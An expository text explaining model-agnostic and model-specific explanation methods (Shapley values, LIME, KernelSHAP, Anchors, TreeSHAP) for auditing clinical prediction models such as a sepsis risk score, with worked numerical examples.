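# Model-specific and model-agnostic explanation methods in the auditing of clinical AI

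## What an explanation method needs from a model

An explanation method relates a model's output to what produced it, usually by scoring how much each input contributed. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so it works on any kind of model. A model-specific method uses the internal structure of one family of models, such as the gradients of a neural network or the splits of a decision tree. The difference matters because auditors of clinical models, who check from outside the developer's team whether a model is safe, accurate and fair in its intended use, often have no access to that structure.

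Epic Systems, one of the largest vendors of electronic health records, sells the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Both versions are proprietary. For *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten doctors and nurses in Chicago who used the first version. The clinicians complained that alerts came without clear reasons, which made it harder for nurses and doctors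 to discuss the patient.

Suppose, then, that a patient on a ward scores 40 and the hospital wants to know why.

### Predictions and attributions

Write the model as a function $f$. Its input $x$ lists what the software knows about one patient (temperature, lactate, age and so on), and $f(x)$ is the score. A feature attribution splits that score into parts, one for each input. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the usual form for a patient $x^*$ with $M$ features:

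$$f(x^*) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j^*$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the average prediction over some reference data (the patients with whom the method compares this one), and $\phi_j^*$ is the contribution of feature $j$. If the average score is 6, the patient's extra 34 points might divide into 15 for lactate, 12 for breathing rate, 9 for low blood pressure and −2 for age. But any four numbers that add up to 34 would satisfy the equation, so the contributions depend on the rule for dividing the points.

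An attribution like this is local, because it concerns one patient, and post hoc, because it is computed after training and leaves the model unchanged. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole population, for instance which inputs drive most of a year's alerts. The alternative to post hoc explanation is an inherently interpretable model, which a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree or a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability). Even a simple model is interpretable only to people who can see its weights. The first Epic model was a penalised logistic regression, and the Chicago clinicians still had no clear reasons for its alerts.

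### The ladder of access

Which explanation methods a hospital can use depends on how much access it has to the model. With the least access, it has only a table of past patients, their records and the score each one received. Most model-agnostic methods cannot work from such a table, even though they ignore the model's internals. LIME and KernelSHAP, two of the best known, alter a patient's inputs and then need the score for the altered patient, which the table does not contain. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) compares eight attribution methods and finds that only its own, cohort Shapley, does not need the prediction function $f$. Cohort Shapley selects the stored patients who resemble the target patient on one feature, then on more, and tracks how the group's mean score changes.

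A surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, is another option on this rung. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) fitted one transparent model to recorded risk scores and a second of the same form to the real outcomes, then looked at where the two disagreed. They checked the approach on a Chicago Police risk score. The police had disclosed that the score used 8 of the 16 recorded features, and the surrogate gave weight only to those eight. That is encouraging, but the method depends on having the right columns. For COMPAS, a proprietary score for reoffending, their statistical test indicated that the public data probably lacked at least one important feature. A hospital auditing a sepsis score is better placed, because the score draws on the hospital's own records, but it still has to find out which fields the score uses.

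The next level is query access, the ability to send the model chosen inputs and read its outputs. This makes all model-agnostic methods available, including counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the score to drop. *Development and internal validation of a machine learning model*, a study of nausea after liver-cancer treatment, computed attributions for a random forest through a wrapper function that returned only the predicted probability. The method also needed reference data, for which the study used the 638 patients in its training set. A hospital auditing a purchased product would normally have to use its own patients instead, which can shift $\phi_0$ and the attributions even though the model has not changed.

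A hospital can run a model without having query access to it, meaning the ability to get scores for inputs it chooses. If the record system computes the score only for real, admitted patients, the hospital has the lowest level of access, however many scores it collects.

The next level is access to the model's internals, meaning its weights, gradients, activations or tree structure. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls full access of this sort white-box and partial access grey-box. It also describes an arrangement in which auditors run any procedure they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the parameters. That could be enough for an explanation method, since auditors can compute gradients without having their own copy of the model.

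Training data and documentation are a separate kind of access, because an auditor can have a developer's documentation without any access to the model. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that such material cannot settle how a model behaves, because the same data and training procedure can yield many models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness. Documentation does answer some questions quickly. For example, anyone with the list of predictors could see that the first Epic model included antibiotics, which Wong and colleagues name as a possible cause of its poor performance. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the alert adds little information.

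Researchers disagree somewhat about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur argue for query access as the minimum because it yields evidence about the model actually in use, exposes few trade secrets and lets an auditor test situations that have not yet arisen. Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can never rule them out. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Cen and Alur accept that queries alone are not enough in every context. The open question is who has to justify access beyond queries.

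### Two labels, one scale

Researchers do not always agree on which explanation methods are model-agnostic and which are model-specific. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) states in its abstract that over 80% of the clinical studies it reviewed used post hoc, model-agnostic approaches "such as SHAP and Grad-CAM", but its taxonomy, a page later, lists Grad-CAM as model-specific. The taxonomy is right, since Grad-CAM builds its heat map from a network's internal gradients. It is more useful to ask what each method needs from a model, and how many kinds of model can supply it, than to ask which label it belongs under.

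| Method | What it needs | Models it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | Stored inputs and scores | Any |
| LIME | Queries | Any |
| KernelSHAP | Queries and reference data | Any |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients of the output with respect to the inputs | Any differentiable model, from logistic regression to large neural networks |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and spatial feature maps | Mainly convolutional networks, the standard design for images |
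| TreeSHAP | Splits and leaf values | Decision trees and ensembles of trees |

Integrated Gradients falls between model-specific and model-agnostic methods. It needs access to a model's internals, but it works on both a network for chest radiographs and one for clinical notes, and requires little information about the architecture of either. Grad-CAM applies more narrowly, and TreeSHAP is narrower still in that it works only on tree-based models.

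In 2022 Epic replaced the logistic regression in its product with a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Integrated Gradients would have worked on the old model but fails on the new one, because a tree's output is flat between splits and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. TreeSHAP works only on tree models, so it could not have been used before the change. An audit procedure that relied on queries would have worked on both versions with, at most, some changes to the list of inputs.

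### The quantity and the way to compute it

Internal access does not always lead to a different kind of explanation. Often it is a faster way to the same number. The clearest case is the Shapley value, a feature's average contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added. With $d$ features,

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

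where $v(S)$ is the value of the model when only the features in $S$ are known. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, sort 24 algorithms by two choices: how to treat a feature as unknown, which fixes $v$, and how to calculate or approximate the sum. The first choice determines the quantity. The second affects only the cost and the error.

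In a toy model from Mase and colleagues, internal access and query access lead to the same explanation. The model has three yes/no features and the formula $f(x) = x_1 - 2x_2$, so the third feature has no effect. The patient has 0 for all three, and all eight combinations are equally common in the reference data. Someone with internal access can read off the weights and multiply each by the patient's value minus the feature's average of 0.5. That gives −0.5 for $x_1$, +1 for $x_2$ and 0 for $x_3$. Someone with query access runs the model on all eight combinations and gets an average of −0.5. Fixing $x_1$ at 0 lowers the average to −1, a change of −0.5. Fixing $x_2$ at 0 as well raises it to 0, a change of +1, and fixing $x_3$ does not change it.

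Suppose that one combination, $(1,1,0)$, never occurs, and that the analyst fills in unknown features only from real patients who match on the known ones. The formula then gives $x_3$ an attribution of 2/63, or about 0.03. This is because $x_3$ carries a little information about the other two features among the seven remaining kinds of patient, and this version of $v$ credits it for that. If the analyst had filled in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, $x_3$ would still have received exactly 0. So a hospital that finds a non-zero attribution for, say, ethnicity cannot conclude that the model uses ethnicity until it knows which rule the software followed. With access to the weights, the hospital could check directly whether the model uses ethnicity, but the attribution would remain ambiguous.

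The choice between model-specific and model-agnostic methods matters more as the number of features grows. Three features have eight subsets, and thirty have over a billion. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that model-agnostic methods must estimate the Shapley value once there are more than a few features, while exact algorithms exist for some models whose structure is known. TreeSHAP is the best-known of these algorithms. Clinical papers often say "we used SHAP", which leaves a reader unsure whether the method was model-specific and whether the values were exact or estimated.

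### Faithful, plausible, robust, accurate

Even an exact calculation may be a poor guide for a clinician, and four properties are easy to run together here.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. If a patient scored high on the first Epic model largely because a doctor had just ordered antibiotics, a faithful attribution would rank that order first, and the doctor would probably find the attribution useless.

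Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a clinician expects to see. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) discusses saliency maps, the heat maps that mark influential parts of an image, for models that predict a difficult airway from a photograph of the face. A map may highlight anatomically sensible regions and still misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) adds that this is a bigger problem for images than for records. A highlighted kidney does not show that the model recognised a kidney, whereas a highlighted glucose value at least has a definite meaning that a doctor can weigh.

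Researchers mostly check whether explanations are plausible. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies, 193 of which validated their explanations in some way. Experts or users checked the explanations in 104 of those, and only 10 relied on quantitative metrics. A radiologist can judge whether a heat map looks right but cannot tell from the map whether it is faithful to the model.

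Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If a little extra noise in a CT scan moves the heat map from the tumour to a rib while the prediction stays the same, the explanation is not robust. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a comparison in which several methods did markedly worse after small changes like this. LIME has a related weakness. It randomly samples altered versions of a patient's data, so two runs on the same patient can give materially different explanations. Wang and colleagues consider this a serious problem for clinical use.

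The model's accuracy is separate from all of these. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, where 0.5 is chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the first Epic model in outside studies, compared with the vendor's 0.76 to 0.83. An explanation could be perfectly faithful to that model even though its predictions are mediocre. The second version does better, at 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Still, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. An attribution method would break down the score for each false alarm just as clearly as for a correct one.

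### Who is asking

The developer, the hospital and the regulator want different things from an explanation. A developer mainly wants to know whether the model has learned something it should not have, such as a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease, like a marker on a radiograph. Developers have every level of access to the model, and a global explanation is often enough for them. A regulator wants to know whether the product does what the manufacturer claims for its intended patients, and the law determines how much of the model the regulator may inspect to find out.

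The hospital has to decide whether to act on a particular patient's score of 40, and whether the model suits its patients in general. Published work offers little help with the first decision. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method. Most offered a global ranking of features, few connected the explanation to a treatment decision, and only a minority of the reviewed studies released a usable model or code. The hospital's question is the most local of the three, and the hospital often has to answer it with the least access to the model.

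## Methods that only query the model

A hospital with query access to a model can use occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP or Anchors. These methods all change values in a patient's record and measure how the model's score changes. They differ in which values they change and how they turn the new scores into an explanation, so they can give different explanations for the same patient and model even when all work as designed.

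A model with two inputs, blood pressure and lactate (which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen), is small enough to check by hand. In this example, the model predicts a risk of 0.05 if lactate is normal, whatever the blood pressure. If lactate is high, the predicted risk is 0.20 with normal pressure and 0.60 with low pressure. The patient has high lactate and low pressure and the reference patient has neither, so the explanation has to account for a rise of 0.55, from 0.05 to 0.60.

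### Removing one input at a time

Occlusion replaces one input with its reference value, keeps the others unchanged and records how far the output falls. On a radiograph, the software covers one patch at a time with grey and shows the decreases in output as a heat map. In the two-input model, restoring normal lactate lowers the risk from 0.60 to 0.05, so lactate scores 0.55. Restoring normal pressure lowers it to 0.20, so pressure scores 0.40. The scores add up to 0.95, but the two inputs together raise the risk by only 0.55. The total is too high because low pressure raises the risk only when lactate is also high, and occlusion counts this joint effect in full for both inputs.

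Changing one input at a time can also understate an input's importance. Suppose a model raises an alert if either creatinine or urea, two measures of kidney function, is high. If both are high, replacing either one with a normal value leaves the alert in place, so both inputs get a score of zero, although together they are the whole reason for the alert. Hospital records contain many overlapping measurements like these.

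Occlusion is still useful for a question about a single input, such as what the model would have output if this patient's lactate had been normal. With 40 inputs and one reference patient, testing every input takes only 41 queries. However, the results of occlusion cannot serve as a breakdown of the score.

### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value deals with joint effects by averaging over orders. The formula in the previous section sums over subsets of features, but an equivalent form shows the orders directly:

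$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(B_j^{\pi}\cup\{j\})-v(B_j^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the $d!$ orders of the $d$ features, and $B_j^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $j$ in that order. In this example $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the patient's values and the rest have the reference patient's. Two inputs have only two orders:

| Order | Lactate adds | Pressure adds |
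|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Pressure first | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The values now sum to 0.55. Lactate on its own accounts for 0.15, and the remaining 0.40 appears only when both inputs are abnormal, so each input gets half of it. In the kidney example, creatinine and urea would each get half of the alert.

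That makes a Shapley value easy to misread. A doctor who sees 0.20 next to blood pressure might expect the model's risk to drop by 0.20 if the pressure were normal. It would drop by 0.40, which is the occlusion figure. (Neither number predicts what treating the pressure would do for the patient, since both describe only the model.)

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, changes many inputs at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For one patient it works like this:

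1. Make several thousand altered copies of the patient, each with a random selection of inputs changed.
2. Query the model for the score of every copy.
3. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the patient.
4. Fit a linear model that uses only a few inputs to the weighted scores, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, the explanation is

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

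where $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the same copy in ones and zeros, with a one for each input that still matches the patient. The candidate $g$ comes from a class $G$ of linear models, $D$ measures distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall off. The term $\Omega(g)$ is infinite for any model with more than $K$ inputs, so it caps the length of the explanation. Searching every set of $K$ inputs would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues instead select them with the Lasso, a regression that shrinks most coefficients to zero, and then refit by least squares.

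For images, LIME treats superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) as the inputs and greys out a random selection of them in each copy. This is much like occlusion with many patches covered at once.

A LIME explanation depends on settings that most users never change. According to its documentation, the LIME library by default sorts each numerical feature into quartiles, makes 5,000 altered copies of the input, reports 10 features and leaves the random seed unset. It sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

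With its default width, LIME is much less local than its name implies. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that a copy's weight depends only on how many of its features fall in a different quartile from the patient's. With 40 features and the library's default width, a copy that differs in $k$ of them gets a weight of $e^{-k/45}$. LIME draws each feature's quartile at random, so a typical copy differs in 30 features and gets a weight of 0.51. A copy that differs in all 40 still gets 0.41, while one that matches the patient in every quartile gets 1. The fitted line therefore describes something close to the model's average behaviour across the reference data.

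If LIME samples the four combinations of lactate and pressure equally often, its coefficients for the two-input model depend only on the kernel width. A very narrow kernel gives 0.55 and 0.40, the same as occlusion. A very wide one gives 0.35 and 0.20, which are the Shapley values, though the two methods do not generally match when there are more than two inputs. The default width gives about 0.39 and 0.24, and the fitted line then puts the patient's risk at 0.54 instead of 0.60.

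There is no generally accepted way to choose the kernel width. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that a model whose output bends sharply needs a narrow kernel, but that it is hard to judge how narrow without knowing the model's shape. Auditors who can only query the model usually don't know its shape. Tuning the width takes repeated runs, and a narrow kernel requires more altered copies of the input because it gives most of them almost no weight.

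LIME's explanations can change with the random seed. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest on breast cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on the same case, with 1,000 perturbed copies per run and five features reported. Only three features appeared consistently, and their ranking varied. Someone who ran LIME once could not tell which of the five features were selected by chance.

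Fixing the seed makes the explanation repeatable, but only by reusing the same random draw. Making more copies works better, since Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. Zhou and colleagues automate this with a method that tests, before adding a feature to the explanation, whether the feature's lead over the runner-up would hold in a fresh sample. If it would not, the method draws more copies. For a lead with a p-value of 0.20 and a required value of 0.05, their formula gives about 3.8 times as many copies. No number of copies can separate two features that matter equally, so they allow for a cap.

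Garreau and von Luxburg show that, sampling noise aside, LIME's coefficients depend only on which quartile each of the patient's values falls in. Generating more copies of the patient's record doesn't change this. Suppose the top quartile of lactate runs from 2.5 to 15 mmol/L. Two otherwise identical patients with lactates of 3 and 14 get the same explanation, even if the model scores them very differently. A third patient, with a lactate of 2.4, may get a completely different explanation.

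As a partial check on the explanation, the LIME library returns the $R^2$ of the fit, which measures how well the line matches the model's scores on the weighted copies. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model is highly non-linear even close to the patient, and a low $R^2$ is a warning of this. An audit that reports LIME coefficients without $R^2$ omits the only evidence about faithfulness that requires no extra queries.

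### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept the weighted regression and asked which weights would make its coefficients equal the Shapley values. They proved that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The contributions must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature matters more. LIME's weights do not guarantee the first condition, as the 0.54 above shows. For $M$ features, the weights that do work are

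$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features that keep the patient's values. The weight is infinite when that number is 0 or $M$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that software handles these two cases as constraints: the intercept must equal the reference output, and the contributions must sum to the difference between the patient's output and that reference.

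With lactate and pressure, only two combinations remain, and both have a weight of ½. The regression looks for two contributions that sum to 0.55 and minimise

$$(0.15-\phi_{\text{lactate}})^2+(0-\phi_{\text{pressure}})^2$$

because high lactate alone adds 0.15 to the risk and low pressure alone adds nothing. The solution is 0.35 and 0.20, the same as averaging over orders.

With 40 features there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, so KernelSHAP samples them. The weights are largest for combinations with very few or nearly all of the patient's values, which are the most informative about a single feature's effect. The 40 combinations with one of the patient's values have about ten times the total weight of the 138 billion combinations with twenty. Lundberg and Lee found that the regression reaches similar accuracy with fewer queries than averaging over random orders.

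However, KernelSHAP results also vary between runs because of sampling error. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a comparison of SHAP and LIME, cites an analysis by Covert and Lee showing that this variance is too large to ignore at practical sample sizes. It therefore measured a noise floor, the change expected from sampling alone, before interpreting any differences between explanations. An auditor can measure the noise floor by running KernelSHAP several times on the same patient's data.

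Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, the SHAP library's implementation of KernelSHAP has by default selected only the top ten features for each explanation. If a model has 40 features, the other 30 get exactly zero, and the selected ten share the whole difference between the prediction and the reference. A zero for ethnicity may therefore mean only that it ranked eleventh. Anyone using KernelSHAP to check whether a model relies on a sensitive feature should turn this selection off.

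### Anchors

Some clinical questions call for a rule instead of a list of numbers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) designed *Anchors* to find a short set of conditions that almost guarantees the model's prediction, whatever the patient's other values are. The method judges a rule $A$ by two quantities:

$$\text{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr],\qquad \text{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

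A rule's precision is the share of altered patients satisfying it who get the same prediction as the real patient. Its coverage is the share of all sampled patients to whom it applies. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95, and the method gives priority to anchors with wider coverage.

Anchors needs a yes-or-no prediction, so a risk score needs a cut-off. Suppose the two-input model raises an alert above 0.5, and that among 100 reference patients 60 have neither abnormality, 20 have only high lactate, 10 have only low pressure and 10 have both. To test a rule, the software holds the rule's conditions fixed and copies the other values from a reference patient. "Pressure is low" has a precision of 30%, because 30 of the 100 have high lactate. "Lactate is high" has a precision of 20%. The search starts from an empty rule and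 adds the most precise condition, low pressure. It then adds high lactate, which raises precision to 100%, and stops with a coverage of 10%.

With a cut-off of 0.15, "lactate is high" would be an anchor by itself and would cover 30%. Two hospitals that run the same model with different alert thresholds can therefore get different rules for the same patient, even with the same reference data.

For real models, the software must estimate each rule's precision from samples. It queries the model mostly about the leading rules until it can distinguish between them, so the number of queries varies from patient to patient.

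Unlike LIME, Anchors shows users exactly which patients a rule covers. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people predicted a model's behaviour more accurately with anchors than with linear explanations. But a precise rule may apply to few patients. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) tested Anchors on four public healthcare datasets and found that coverage shrank as the precision threshold rose. Precision is also measured on altered patients that the software creates, so a hospital cannot assume that a rule with 95% precision will hold for 95% of its own patients who fit it.

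### What one explanation costs

KernelSHAP needs the most queries of the four by a wide margin in ordinary use. The SHAP documentation gives the default number of feature combinations as twice the number of features plus 2,048, which is 2,128 for 40 features. The newest version in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) is 0.52.0, from May 2026. For each combination, the software fills in the missing features from every reference patient in turn and averages the outputs. With 100 reference patients, that makes

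$$2{,}128 \times 100 = 212{,}800$$

model evaluations for one explanation. LIME's default is 5,000, and occlusion against the same 100 reference patients would take 4,001.

The 212,800 evaluations for one patient take three and a half minutes on a server that returns 1,000 scores a second, but about six hours through a vendor's interface that returns ten a second. An audit of 500 patients would need 106 million evaluations, or about 30 hours even at the faster rate. Running time also depends on the type of model. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network.

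The easiest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer reference patients. For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or summarizing the data into clusters, and one reference patient would reduce the total to 2,128. However, changing the reference data can change the explanation. If the model is made of decision trees and the auditor can read them, TreeSHAP avoids the sampling.

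### Patients who could not exist

The main weakness of all four methods is that they can make the model score patients who could not exist. KernelSHAP combines the patient's values with a reference patient's. If the patient's diastolic pressure is 95 and the reference patient's systolic pressure is 80, the model may have to score someone whose systolic pressure is below their diastolic, which is impossible. LIME draws each feature separately, and Garreau and von Luxburg note that the copies therefore don't reflect even strong correlations in the data.

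Impossible patients can easily outnumber realistic ones. Suppose a dataset contains five pairs of features, such as two measures of kidney function, and the two features in each pair always fall in the same quartile as each other. LIME puts them in the same quartile only a quarter of the time. The chance that a copy has matching quartiles in all five pairs is $(1/4)^5$, or about one in a thousand.

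Training doesn't cover unrealistic inputs, so the model's output on them may be close to arbitrary, and the explanation averages that output in with the rest. A dishonest developer can also exploit this. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites work showing that an adversary can use a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its bias from both LIME and SHAP.

One remedy is to fill in missing features with values that fit the known ones. *RelShap* (2026) lists several ways to estimate the conditional distributions this requires, including multivariate Gaussians and the empirical data. However, each combination of known features needs its own distribution. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says such distributions are hard to model when there are many features and take a lot of computation to estimate during use. Conditional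 filling also changes what the Shapley value measures. In the previous section, for example, a feature with no effect received a value of 2/63.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) takes the missing values from the $k$ training patients most similar on the known features, which avoids explicitly modeling the distribution. This is simpler, but it requires choosing $k$ and a similarity measure, and with 30 known features even the closest patient may not be very similar.

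A third approach is to let the method alter patient records freely and discard the unrealistic results. This requires a second model to identify those results, and *RelShap* warns that the explanations may depend on that model's quality. An auditor would have to validate the second model as well as the clinical one.

An explanation method can also use only real patients, as cohort Shapley does. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a version of LIME that fits its line to nearby training cases instead of random copies. This removes the randomness, but the line may fit badly where there are few nearby cases, as there may be for a patient with a rare disease or an unusual combination of conditions.

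All of these remedies need patient records, and they work least well for unusual patients, whom a hospital may have the most reason to ask about. Unrealistic inputs are useful in some audits. An auditor testing whether a model responds to recorded sex, for example, may want to change only that field, even when the resulting record makes no medical sense. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that drawing absent features without regard to the known ones isolates the model's response to particular features, but can give misleading attributions when features are highly correlated. Analysts in the same study rated several kinds of Shapley explanation for clarity, and gave the highest rating to a version that draws every absent feature independently, which makes impossible inputs more common.

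## Methods that read the model's internals

In the previous section's example, KernelSHAP needed 212,800 model evaluations to estimate the Shapley values for one patient's score. If the model consists of decision trees and the auditor has the file that stores them, TreeSHAP can compute exact Shapley values in a fraction of a second. The method comes from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* by Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018).

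### TreeSHAP

Suppose the model that predicts risk from lactate and blood pressure is a single tree. It splits on lactate first and then, if lactate is high, on pressure. Of the 100 patients in its training data, 80 had normal lactate, 15 had high lactate only, and 5 had both high lactate and low pressure. Tree software usually stores how many training patients went down each branch. When a feature is unknown, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by these counts:

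| Known inputs | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Lactate is high | 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Pressure is low | 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Lactate adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.44 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.32. Pressure adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its value is 0.18. The two values sum to 0.50, the rise from the training average of 0.10 to the patient's 0.60.

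An older shortcut, the Saabas method, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. The average rises from 0.10 to 0.30 at the lactate split and from 0.30 to 0.60 at the pressure split, so lactate gets 0.20 and pressure gets 0.30. The ranking reverses only because the tree tests pressure last. Lundberg, Erion and Lee show that under this method a feature's score can fall when the model is changed to rely on it more.

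With two features there are only four subsets to work through. For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each and $M$ features, the time for this direct calculation grows as $TL2^M$. TreeSHAP avoids the $2^M$ because a leaf depends only on the features along the path to it. If $P$ is the set of features on the path to a leaf with value $c$, that leaf contributes

$$v_{\text{leaf}}(S)=c\prod_{j\in P\cap S}o_j\prod_{j\in P\setminus S}z_j$$

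when the features in $S$ are known. Here $o_j$ is 1 if the patient's value of feature $j$ leads down this path and 0 if it does not, and $z_j$ is the share of training patients who took the path at the splits on $j$. On its way down the tree, the algorithm keeps a running total for each size of subset, since the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. At the leaf it takes out one feature at a time to find what that feature adds. A path in a tree of depth $D$ has at most $D$ features, so the total time grows as $TLD^2$.

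For 40 features and trees of depth 6, $2^M$ is about 30 billion times $D^2$. Lundberg, Erion and Lee took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features. At that speed, an audit of 500 patients would take 40 seconds, compared with about 30 hours for KernelSHAP in the earlier example.

This speed also makes it practical to compute interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from its joint effects. In the lactate example, they would show the joint effect of 0.40 separately instead of giving half to each input, and a doctor would find that explanation much harder to misread. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that, for a kidney disease model with 333 features, sampling methods would need over three years of processor time to compute interaction values with little noise.

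### Training counts or reference patients

TreeSHAP also has a version that fills in unknown features from reference patients, as KernelSHAP does. With the healthy reference patient, it gives the same values as KernelSHAP, 0.35 for lactate and 0.20 for pressure. These values are also exact. They explain why this patient scores higher than that one healthy patient, whereas 0.32 and 0.18 explain why the patient scores higher than the average training patient.

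It would be natural to assume that using training counts amounts to using all the training patients as references. It does not. Suppose 5 of the 80 patients with normal lactate had low pressure:

| How TreeSHAP fills in unknown features | Base | Lactate | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training counts | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| One healthy reference patient | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| All 100 training patients as references | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

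When lactate is known to be high, the training-count version estimates the chance of low pressure from only the 20 patients with high lactate, a quarter of whom had low pressure. But when pressure is known to be low, it still uses a 20% chance of high lactate, although half of the patients with low pressure had high lactate. It therefore accounts for the correlation in only one direction, which depends on the order of the splits. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to an implicit assumption that the features used for splitting are independent of the others. As a result, two trees that give every patient the same score can still get different attributions. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), one feature's attributions have opposite signs in the two trees.

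The training-count version is easier for auditors to use because the counts come with the model file and the calculation needs no patient data. But it compares each patient with the developer's training patients, who may differ a lot from the hospital's own. A hospital that wants to know why a patient stands out from its other patients needs the reference version.

Computing time used to be a reason to avoid reference patients, since it grew with their number, but it is no longer much of an obstacle. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, explained 3 million predictions against 5 million reference rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. Even so, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, describe the training-count version as the most widely used. Their faster code for it is now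 part of XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, and the SHAP library calls that code automatically. Readers of an audit report that names only "TreeSHAP" can't tell which version was used, and therefore which question it answered.

Exact computation removes KernelSHAP's sampling error, but the reference version can still create impossible patients because it too combines one patient's values with another's.

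The units of TreeSHAP's contributions can also mislead. Boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes usually add up their outputs as log odds and convert the total to a probability at the end. By default, TreeSHAP explains the total before conversion, so a contribution of +1 raises a risk of 5% to about 12%, but a risk of 50% to 73%.

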